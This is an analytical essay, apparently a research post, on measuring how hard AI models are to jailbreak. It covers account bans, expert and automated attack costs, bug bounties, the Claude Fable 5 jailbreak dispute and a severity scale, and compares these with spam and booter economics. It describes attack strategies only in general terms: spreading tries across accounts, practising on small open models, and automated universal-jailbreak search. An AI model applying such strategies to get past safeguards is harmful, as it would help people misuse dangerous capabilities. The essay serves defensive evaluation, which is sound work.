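| 0.1% | 20% | $5 | $1,050 |
| 1% | 20% | 1 cent | $5.20 |

In this example, bans raise the cost of a jailbreak more than a tenfold cut in the success rate does, and the two together multiply it 210-fold. But bans are almost useless if accounts cost a cent, and Gmail accounts once sold for less than that. So the checks that make accounts expensive, such as phone codes and perhaps even CAPTCHAs, are part of an AI company's defence against jailbreaks.

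OpenAI reviews accounts that cross risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them. It calls this "a coarse tool", because security researchers and biologists can look like attackers. If a company with 100 million users wrongly bans one in 10,000, it locks out 10,000 people.

The formula simplifies by treating every try alike. A company may ban an account only after a pattern of suspicious requests, so a careful attacker can spread her attempts over several accounts. Suspicion can also lower p before any ban. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. If this makes the model more cautious, each further try from a flagged account is less likely to succeed.

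Attackers can also practise where nobody can ban them. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model small enough for anyone to run at home, then used them on a larger model from the same family, where the attacks worked on 15% of the requests. If such practice raised our attacker's success rate from 1% to 15% per try, her cost would fall from $105 to $7, even with the same bans.

Outsiders can't easily measure b. Testers who work with a company's permission presumably keep their accounts however many attacks they send, so their results leave out this part of the cost. A company could measure b by having some testers buy ordinary accounts and attack without telling the staff who handle bans.

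### Whose hours, and at whose prices?

The number of hours needed to break a defence depends on who does the work. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. Keeping the same team helps, but Davies says that whenever defenders improve, the attackers at AISI develop more sophisticated methods. A defence that takes them seven hours to break this year may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours last year. Evaluators can correct for this by having the same people attack the old and new models at about the same time, ideally several times each, and reporting the ratio of hours. We still wouldn't know how long an amateur would need, and a defence that stops amateurs may barely slow an expert.

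The problem with dollar costs is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Irregular gives the example of a task that costs $500 today and might cost $50 in a year. Suppose a company improves its safeguards so that a jailbreak takes ten times as many tries, while the price of a try falls by 90%. The cost per success stays the same. As with CAPTCHAs, today's price shows what an attacker can afford, but to tell whether the safeguards improved, testers should price both versions at the same day's rates or count tokens.

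Automation is harder to deal with, because it can replace the expert altogether. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which thousands of hours of human effort had rarely achieved. Writing such a program takes expert time only once, and after that each new jailbreak takes mostly computing and access to the model. A safeguard that once took an expert seven hours to break might then take almost no human time. Hours alone would no longer be a good measure of cost, so testers would have to estimate the cost of both the human and the automated route and report the lower figure.

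Defenders can automate the search as well. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks with the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak tax was almost zero. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI's fixes. At $1 an hour, the search would have cost over $700,000. But an attacker can spend far less, as AISI's experts showed when they kept finding other universal jailbreaks.

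Account bans may be more useful against programs than against experts, because a program that searches by trial and error usually needs many more tries. With the 20% chance of losing a $5 account on each try, an expert who needs 100 tries pays about $105 on top of wages. A program that needs 100,000 tries pays about $105,000, and cheaper computing hardly reduces that, since almost all of it is spent on new accounts. The attacker's best response would be to write a program that needs fewer tries, or one that does most of its searching on a model she runs herself.

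## Bounties and the time to the first jailbreak

A company can pay experts to attack its model and record their hours, or it can offer a prize to anyone who breaks it. If a $25,000 prize for a jailbreak goes unclaimed, finding one would probably cost the people who tried more than $25,000, counting the value of their time. Schechter made this argument about software.

The *time to first jailbreak* is the delay between a model's release and the first public jailbreak. Anyone who follows the news can work it out, and a short delay looks like a sign of weak safeguards. This delay and bounty figures both depend heavily on how many people try and on what counts as a jailbreak.

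### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a search for universal jailbreaks. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 made a real attempt. They had two months to find one method that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000.

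Nobody managed all ten questions. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for jailbreaks that worked on some of them.

The hours participants spent are a better measure of their effort than the unclaimed $15,000 prize. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants found no universal jailbreak in that time, which would be worth about $236,000 at $50 an hour.

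But the prototype was too strict to use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic also excluded one report that had looked like a universal jailbreak, because it relied on a programming error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Excluding it was fair in a test of the filter, but a real attacker could have used the error.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety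 Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

All four winners had the eight answers, so the difference would matter only to an attacker who wanted more than those. Only the universal jailbreak would be likely to work on a ninth question without a new search.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason was that a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with nearly every step. The most successful participant in the first bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. At that rate, if the steps were independent, a novice would get detailed answers for all ten steps only 0.6% of the time. Anthropic's argument is weaker for hacking, where a single exploit can do serious damage.

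The challenge was also easier than a real attack. An automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. And Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week, although it would normally update them when it noticed a successful attack.

### Prizes without results

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated filter. TIME reported that month, in *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company's bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, and that Anthropic had patched it and paid the finder $25,000. Anthropic's note on the close of the May bounty doesn't give the number of entrants or the hours they spent, so we can't tell whether the winner was one of hundreds who tried or one of five.

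OpenAI has published even less. For its ChatGPT agent, it offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had the same terms. In the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize and made the bounty an ongoing private programme.

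Schechter proposes that a company raise its reward when nobody claims the old one, so OpenAI's doubling of its reward could mean that nobody had claimed the one for jailbreaking GPT-5.5. OpenAI could equally have wanted to attract better people, or to find jailbreaks sooner because its models had become more capable. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and the July announcement gives no results.

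Paying only the first winner also makes an unclaimed prize weaker evidence that a system is hard to jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak takes 200 hours of steady work, worth $10,000. Someone working alone would come out $15,000 ahead with a $25,000 prize. But if ten equally fast people compete, each spends $10,000 worth of work on a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth $2,500. They may all decide not to try, leaving the prize unclaimed even though a jailbreak costs less than half the prize money.

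### No jailbreaks in 1,000 hours

Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour of effort. The chance that T hours go by without one is then e^(−rT), the same formula as for a software bug that survives random testing. This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So if testers find nothing in T hours,

r is below about 3/T, with 95% confidence

After 1,000 hours without a jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. If the public then spends 10,000 hours on the model, it could find 30 jailbreaks. It could also find none, because the test sets no lower limit on the rate.

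The same calculation works for Anthropic's published tests, with a slightly different formula where testers found one universal jailbreak. The third row covers a later version of the filters, from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and the last covers the bounty Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Fable 5.

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest likely rate per 1,000 hours |
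|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 4,720 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Next-generation filters | 1,700 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Fable 5 bounty | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |

The limits get looser down the table, even though Anthropic's filters have probably improved. The only certain change is that each test was shorter than the one before. The next-generation filters also did well at a much harder task, since they refused only 0.05% of harmless requests, while the prototype refused 44% of all traffic.

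The top two rows don't show that the public challenge had weaker safeguards. If both systems were equally hard to break, the one universal jailbreak would have had a 44% chance of turning up in the challenge, because 44% of the combined hours went into it.

Long tests are expensive. To show that people find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, a company would need 30,000 hours of testing without one. At $50 an hour, the testers' time would cost $1.5 million.

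The number of attempts made in an hour also varies. Participants in the public challenge sent about 80 messages an hour, while testers of the next-generation filters made about 116 attempts an hour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore counts serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. It leaves out people whose queries the filters seldom blocked, since they may have been using their access for something else. The best system had one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. Because that rate is based on a single event, the true rate could be almost five times as high. Some queries also take more effort than others.

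### Ten thousand attackers

If one attacker needs 1,000 hours on average to find a jailbreak, ten attackers working separately will find the first in about 100 hours. Ten thousand will find it in six minutes, even though the model is equally strong in each case.

The time to first jailbreak can therefore put two models in the wrong order:

| Model | Average effort per jailbreak | People trying | Average wait for the first |
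|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 100 hours | 10 | 10 hours |
| Famous | 1,000 hours | 10,000 | 6 minutes |

The famous model is ten times as hard to break, but its first jailbreak comes 100 times sooner.

Six minutes is unrealistic because 10,000 people would start with many of the same well-known tricks, so they wouldn't try 10,000 times as many different attacks as one person. They also need time to learn how a new filter behaves. In the public challenge, all four full successes came in the last two days of seven. If people had put in equal effort every day and succeeded at a constant rate, all four would come that late in only about one in 150 challenges. Participants were probably getting better as they worked through the levels, and Anthropic added the cash prizes only on the third day.

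If attackers improve with practice, the limits in the earlier table are too optimistic. A thousand hours without a jailbreak are then weaker evidence about the next thousand than the formula implies.

The first public jailbreak may also not be the first one found. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI models, says it already had 11 jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 when another one made headlines. 0DIN has an interest in advertising its collection, but people do have reasons to keep jailbreaks private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found. A better reporting system could lead to more private reports and fewer public posts, which would lengthen the time to the first public jailbreak without making any model harder to break.

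Still, a company has good reason to worry about the first public jailbreak, because other attackers can copy it.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 has extra filters, and when they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead.

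Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much with them. It didn't claim that the model was unbreakable.

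The public can spend far more time attacking a model than the thousand hours in the bounty. Anthropic later said the model had been released to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of the first 100 million spent an hour trying to break it, that would total 10,000 hours, ten times as many as in the bounty.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate filters that guard against the worst misuse. According to Anthropic, some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and the rest contained general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found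 no sign that anybody had got dangerous content past the filters.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) does not make that distinction between a model and its filters, and counts the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed.

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak.

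A reported jailbreak did play a part in the withdrawal, but apparently not Pliny's. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, and Kahn (2026), in Fortune, also traces it to Amazon's finding. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic repeated the tasks on other models. Three weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic had sent the report to, also thought the order was a mistake. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for people defending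 software.

Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Moussouris was at least partly right about the downside for defenders. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned the next day.

### What counts as a break?

The time to Fable 5's first jailbreak depends on the definition:

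| What counts as a jailbreak | First reported |
|---|---|
| The model keeps answering after it has refused | Within days |
| It does something the filters were set to block, even if weaker models can do it too | Within three days |
| One method unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour | None by June 30 |

Even the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the public could use the model for only three of those 21 days.

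The middle row includes requests that Anthropic considers harmless but blocks as a safety margin. The company thinks the jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only into that margin. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets the company reclassify an embarrassing jailbreak as minor after the fact. A scale the company has published in advance would make that harder.

Anthropic released a draft of such a scale soon after Fable 5 returned. It rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

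- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

These four factors, which a count of jailbreaks leaves out, correspond quite well to the attacker's costs and benefits. Capability gain is close to V, the value of a success, since nobody needs to pay for a jailbreak that does only what a free tool already does. Breadth determines how many attacks can share the fixed cost. Ease of weaponization mostly affects the marginal cost, and discoverability mostly affects the fixed cost of obtaining the jailbreak.

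If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have received a high rating. Today, a jailbreak that produced the same output would get zero, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell.

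Rating jailbreaks against freely available tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a problem for measuring progress over several years. As the tools improve, the same jailbreaks get lower ratings, even if the company hasn't changed its safeguards. A company that wants to show progress should rate its old and new jailbreaks against the same set of tools.

The rule could also let companies use each other's jailbreaks as an excuse. Suppose attackers can find a dangerous kind of vulnerability only by jailbreaking either of two companies' models. Each company could rate its own jailbreak at zero because attackers can already use the other's model. But if both companies fixed their models, attackers would lose the capability.

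Anthropic has an interest in how the scale turns out. It proposed the scale after losing its best models because of a jailbreak report that would probably be rated CJS-0. Its partners in the work include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI services. The company can raise a rating above the calculated level, for instance when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, but it can't lower one, which limits leniency. Outsiders can also check the capability gain by giving the same task to other models. But a rating would be more convincing if it came from someone with no product to sell.

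### Reporting a bounty properly

Suppose a company runs a public challenge on two successive models and publishes everything:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total hours | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Jailbreaks found | 10 | 12 |
| Average wait for the first | 5 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Hours per jailbreak | 500 | 1,667 |

Each jailbreak of the new model took more than three times as much work, but a journalist who knew only the number of jailbreaks, or the time to the first, would conclude that the new model was weaker. The hours per jailbreak, unlike the average waits, don't depend on a constant rate or on everyone starting together.

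The company should also publish the prize, because a larger one may attract people with more skill, who need fewer hours to find a jailbreak. If it had raised the prize from $10,000 to $50,000 between the two challenges, the new model's real improvement would probably be larger than the table shows. Severity ratings could change the conclusion in either direction. If the old model's ten jailbreaks were all narrow and two of the new model's twelve were universal, an attacker planning a long project might do better attacking the new model, even though finding a jailbreak takes more hours.

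## Spam and AI misuse, judged by what attackers earn

The best argument for measuring what attackers earn is that most spammers will carry on until spam stops being profitable, however much of it filters catch. Detection rates and CAPTCHA prices each measure one factor in profit, while income also reflects how attackers responded, such as by sending more messages or finding new customers.

In spring 2008, the Storm *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) advertised an online pharmacy by email. Researchers slipped a few test accounts onto its mailing lists. Gmail kept more than 99.99% of the ads out of the inbox, and Hotmail stopped them all. Storm's owners kept sending anyway, probably at a profit. Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo together made up only about a sixth of the addresses on the lists, and many smaller email providers seemed to have no effective filter.

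### 350 million emails and 28 sales

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues ran that test in *Spamalytics* (2008) as part of a larger study of how often spam leads to a sale. Outsiders could already estimate the price of sending spam and the commission on a sale, because people in the business advertised both. But they had no good way to tell how many emails it took to make one sale.

Storm's owners sent instructions from their servers to infected machines through other infected machines. The researchers ran eight of these go-betweens themselves. As instructions passed through, they replaced the links in the emails with links to their own close copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" gave an error message. The researchers counted that click as a sale and collected no card details. They argued that this did no harm, since Storm would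 have sent the emails anyway and the people who clicked landed on a harmless site.

They also had to separate customers from security companies' software, which automatically follows links in spam and made about 87% of the page requests. After 26 days, they had these results:

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the lists | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Emails accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 24% |
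| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Income per million emails was therefore

$2,731.88 / 347.6 ≈ $7.86

Hiring someone to send a million spam emails cost just under $80. The spammer would also have had to share the income with the pharmacy, and if he kept half, he would have earned less than $4 per million emails. Anyone who paid for delivery would therefore have lost about 95% of the money.

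The researchers' explanation is that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves, so an extra email cost them almost nothing. Storm also sent emails that tricked people into infecting their own computers, and only the owners had a reason to send those. They went to a nearly identical mix of email providers as the pharmacy ads, which suggests that the same people sent both.

The owners' main cost would then be building and maintaining the botnet, a fixed cost that the researchers put at two or three good programmers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, and extrapolated that the whole campaign took in about $9,500 on each day it was active. If the owners kept half of that and paid three programmers $100,000 a year each, they would cover a year's wages in about 63 days of sending. If they sent all year, filters would have had to cut their sales by about another five sixths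 before they lost money.

Storm's owners could also earn money by selling access to newly infected computers. The researchers estimated that the infection emails could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. Such access reportedly sells for $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, so a day's infections would be worth at most about $1,500, much less than the pharmacy sales.

All of this rests on 28 attempted purchases, some of which might have failed. By chance alone, the true average for a campaign like this could be anywhere from about 19 to 40. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to apply their rate to other kinds of spam. But even a rough measurement was a big improvement on the guesses. An IBM security expert had said that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day", while the researchers estimated about $7,000 a day, averaged over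 the whole period.

### From an email to a bank in Azerbaijan

On October 27, 2010, a botnet called Grum sent out an email advertising Viagra. Its link used a domain name from a Russian registrar and led to an online shop hosted in Brazil, which sent customers to a payment page in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced sales like this one to find which part of the business would be hardest for spammers to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, visited the sites, and sorted them by the *affiliate programme* behind each one. Such a programme runs the shops, takes payments, arranges delivery, and pays independent spammers a 30–50% commission for bringing in customers. The researchers then made more than 100 purchases and,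 for 76 of them, learned from the card issuer which bank received the money.

| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar sold almost 40% | Often under $1 |
| Web server | One company hosted over 10% | From $30 a month, on demand |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95% | Days or weeks, plus fees |

Spammers can produce endless new emails and buy new web addresses for almost nothing, but they can run out of banks willing to handle their card payments. Few banks will knowingly do so for shops that advertise through spam, and customers in Western countries mostly want to pay by card.

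The 95% figure depends on the assumption that every shop in an affiliate programme used the same bank. This held in the researchers' purchases, with two exceptions. In another four months of buying, they found only one new bank, although several programmes switched between known banks. So in 2011 there was good evidence that payments were a weak point, but nobody had yet shown what would happen if defenders attacked it.

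### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Visa tightened its rules on risky sellers in June 2011, and owners of well-known brands began to use a quicker complaints procedure. In this procedure, a brand owner buys something from a site that sells fakes, and Visa or MasterCard traces the bank that took the payment. The bank must then deal with the seller or face a fine. According to Savage (2013), Microsoft began complaining about sellers of counterfeit software in November 2011.

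In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) regularly placed test orders with 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints by brand owners and which accounts the complaints concerned. All but a handful of these accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

Accounts close for other reasons too, so the researchers compared what happened next with and without a complaint. These percentages come from their counts:

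| | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that closed | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
| Next order went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next order went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but these numbers show no sign that complaints put more pharmacies out of business. They may have put more software sellers out of business, but the 38% is only six of 16 accounts. Sellers had also started refusing orders they suspected were tests, so a shop that turned away the researchers may still have been serving real customers.

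Other evidence suggests that the damage to software sellers was much more serious. In late November 2011, one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", where "OEM" is the trade's name for pirated software. By January 2013, Savage reported that 90% of the software programmes had folded and that new ones shut down quickly. The remaining spammers wouldn't sell Microsoft products. The campaign probably worked so well because Microsoft pursued every programme and complained again whenever one found a new bank.

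McCoy and colleagues didn't have the sellers' accounts, so they couldn't say how far income fell. But losing a bank was expensive, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's takings for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller that takes $1 million a month and has 10% held back for six months could lose $600,000 when its account closes. The test order behind the complaint costs a few tens of dollars.

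The pharmacies' attempts to protect themselves also drove away customers. One began asking new customers for photo identification, and a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some swapped brand-name drugs for generic equivalents to give brand owners less to complain about, but an American who wants Viagra may not recognise "sildenafil citrate". Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, which put the bank at risk of a large fine. Almost 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct category code in 2010, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one.

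Spam's share of email wouldn't have revealed any of this. In June 2012, in the middle of the payment campaign, KrebsOnSecurity's *PharmaLeaks* (2012) noted that the share had been creeping up since April. *Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting* (Chachra, McCoy and colleagues, 2014) put it at 70% for 2013. Much of that spam presumably advertised other things, so these figures don't contradict the reports of closures. A filter's detection rate wouldn't have revealed the change either, because closing a bank account doesn't directly affect which emails the filter catches.

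### How much a fall in income hurts

We do have the accounts of one pharmacy programme, Rx-Promotion, from before the complaints began. The journalist Brian Krebs obtained leaked databases from it and two others, and gave them to researchers. From March to September 2010, Rx-Promotion took in $7.8 million. Commissions, drugs, shipping and card fees used up $5.5 million and overheads another $1 million. If sales had halved while overheads stayed the same, the result would have been:

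| | Actual | Half the sales |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $7.8 million | $3.9 million |
| Costs that vary with sales | $5.5 million | $2.8 million |
| Overheads | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Profit | $1.3 million | $0.1 million |

Halving the income would have removed about 90% of the profit. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Rx-Promotion could no longer take card payments for certain controlled drugs. It lost sales, had to pay large fines, and made a loss in at least one month.

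The best measurement of a fall in income comes from a different business, vDOS, which was a *booter*, a service that rents out attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. After somebody hacked vDOS and leaked its database, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy used the data in *Booted* to study how losing access to PayPal affected it. Over two years, vDOS had earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks, or about 65 cents per attack.

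In 2015, researchers posed as customers of nearly two dozen booters to find their PayPal accounts, and PayPal began closing the accounts and seizing the balances. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that the monthly income of the booter vDOS fell from over $42,000 just before this effort began to just over $20,000 in its last full month. In August 2015, PayPal payments were $12,458 below their average for the previous five months, and a $6,360 rise in Bitcoin payments replaced only about half of the loss. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found that customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

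The number of attacks also fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. Some customers may have moved to other booters, but PayPal was closing those booters' accounts too. We can't be sure the closures caused the whole decline, since the study had no comparison with a similar booter that PayPal left alone. But the fall lasted about a year, and the link to payments is quite direct.

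vDOS had very low costs, so unlike Rx-Promotion it could lose half its income and still make a healthy profit. Its owners stayed in business until the authorities arrested them in 2016. To know how close attackers are to giving up, a defender therefore needs at least a rough idea of their costs as well as their income.

### What do people earn by misusing AI?

Public evidence on AI misuse is thin, and more of it concerns demand than earnings. AI companies publish reports on misuse they have detected. They can see from users' prompts that somebody was writing fraudulent emails or malware, but the victims pay elsewhere, so the companies usually can't tell how much money the fraud brought in, if any. If a report mentions an extortion demand for $100,000, the victim may have paid all of it or nothing. The number of accounts a company bans can also rise simply because it has got better at detecting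 misuse.

Advertisements for jailbroken or unrestricted models show that somebody hopes to sell them. Like forum listings for exploits, they give asking prices, and a buyer who pays for a special criminal model may get an ordinary chatbot with a jailbreak that is already public. Early estimates of underground markets had a similar problem because they relied on the stolen goods people offered for sale. According to Levchenko and colleagues, Herley and Florêncio objected that these estimates confused claimed losses with true ones, and suspected that few of the sellers made much money.

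The price of a stolen AI account is hard to interpret. If it falls from $20 to $5, criminals may have lost interest because safeguards improved. Or thieves may have stolen so many accounts that they are competing on price, which makes misuse cheaper. Many buyers may also just want a cheap subscription for permitted uses.

A criminal's total income would exaggerate what AI contributes. Imagine a fraudster who makes $10,000 a month without AI and $13,000 with a leading company's model, after paying for it. The model is worth $3,000 a month to her. If the company's safeguards shut her out and she makes $12,000 a month with an open-weight model instead, the safeguards have cost her $1,000 a month. The company has made a little progress, even though she remains a successful fraudster. To measure that progress, researchers would need to know what she could earn with the next best tool.

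People who sell jailbroken access would be easier to study, because their income depends on the jailbreak. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated spam-advertised shops' sales from the outside by placing pairs of test orders. If a shop numbers its orders in sequence, the gap between two order numbers shows roughly how many orders came in between. Suppose a seller charges $50 for a subscription to a jailbroken model. If researchers buy one at the start of a month and another at the end, and the order numbers are 400 apart, the seller took in about $20,000 that month. If the gap falls to 100 after the AI company improves its safeguards, and stays there, the seller's income has fallen to about $5,000 a month.

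A fall in a spam-advertised seller's orders, estimated from its order numbers, would be much better evidence of progress than a count of banned accounts, as long as the researchers checked several sellers to see whether the customers had gone to a rival. They would also have to rule out that the seller had changed its numbering, or that many of the orders had failed at the payment stage.

The experience with spam and booters suggests that closing the payment accounts of people who sell jailbroken AI services could work too. A seller whose jailbreak stops working can connect the service to another company's model, or to an open-weight one, and customers may hardly notice. But a better jailbreak won't help a seller who can no longer take cards. The effect depends on the customers. Many people who used the booter vDOS gave up when they couldn't pay with PayPal, but professional criminals may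 already be comfortable with Bitcoin.

### Hidden income and unreliable losses

Researchers need unusual access to see what attackers earn. They could study the Storm botnet because its design let them put their own machines between its operators and the infected computers, and vDOS because somebody had hacked it. Nobody can count on getting such data every month, so attackers' income can't replace a filter's daily statistics.

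Test purchases are easier to repeat, but sellers learn to spot them. McCoy (2016) describes criminal payment processors that shared blacklists and built systems to reject investigators' orders while letting real customers through. Rejected orders may make an active seller look closed. Researchers can reduce the problem by varying their names, cards and internet addresses, and by checking whether the seller's affiliates are complaining about lost income.

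Asking victims how much they lost is an unreliable alternative, because a few people suffer most of the losses and a survey reaches very few of them. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey and only one reports a loss, of $50,000. The average loss is $50 per person, which becomes $10 billion in a country of 200 million adults. If that person added a zero by mistake, the estimate should have been $1 billion. If the survey had missed that person, the estimate would have been zero. Next year's estimate could therefore rise or fall by billions without any change in crime.

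Even accurate estimates of victims' losses would differ from attackers' income. A website that goes offline for a day might lose thousands of dollars in sales, while vDOS earned about 65 cents from the average attack. If the website buys better protection and loses only an hour's sales next time, its losses fall sharply, but vDOS may earn the same. Losses are a good measure of harm to victims, which is what the public mostly cares about, but a poor guide to whether attackers are about to give up.

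Some attackers want to do damage and don't care about money. If they buy what they need from someone who sells it for profit, the seller's income can still be informative. Many of vDOS's customers presumably wanted to hurt a rival or settle a grudge, but its owners wanted to be paid, and attacks fell when paying them became harder. Sellers' income might also be informative about people who buy jailbreaks, but not about people who write their own, since they buy nothing except access to the model.

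## Three questions that decide which measure fits

Filter makers, security economists and researchers of criminal markets could agree on the numbers but disagree about whether defenders are making progress, because they have different attackers in mind. A spammer buys a new CAPTCHA answer for every account, needs millions of emails to get through, and can switch to text messages if email stops being profitable. Somebody who wants a model's help with a biological weapon may need only one jailbreak, which someone else may have already found. Before choosing a measure, we should ask how often the attacker must pay to get past the defense, how many successes she needs, and what she would do if the attack became too expensive.

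### Does the attacker pay once or every time?

Unlike a CAPTCHA answer, a universal jailbreak keeps working for anyone who has a copy until the company blocks it. Someone has to find it only once, so the effort is spread across all its uses.

Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,050 to find. If attackers use it 500 times before the company blocks it, they spend $2.10 per use, but if they use it only ten times, they spend $105. The model was equally hard to break in both cases, so testers who recorded the hours or dollars needed to find the jailbreak would report the same number.

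If attackers use a jailbreak u times a day and it works for L days, then, leaving out the model's usage fees,

cost per use = F / (u × L)

where F is the cost of finding it. Halving the jailbreak's lifetime has the same effect as doubling the cost of finding it. The two models that AISI's expert broke in ten minutes and seven hours differed by a factor of 42. A company could raise attackers' cost per use by the same factor if it blocked each jailbreak after one day instead of six weeks.

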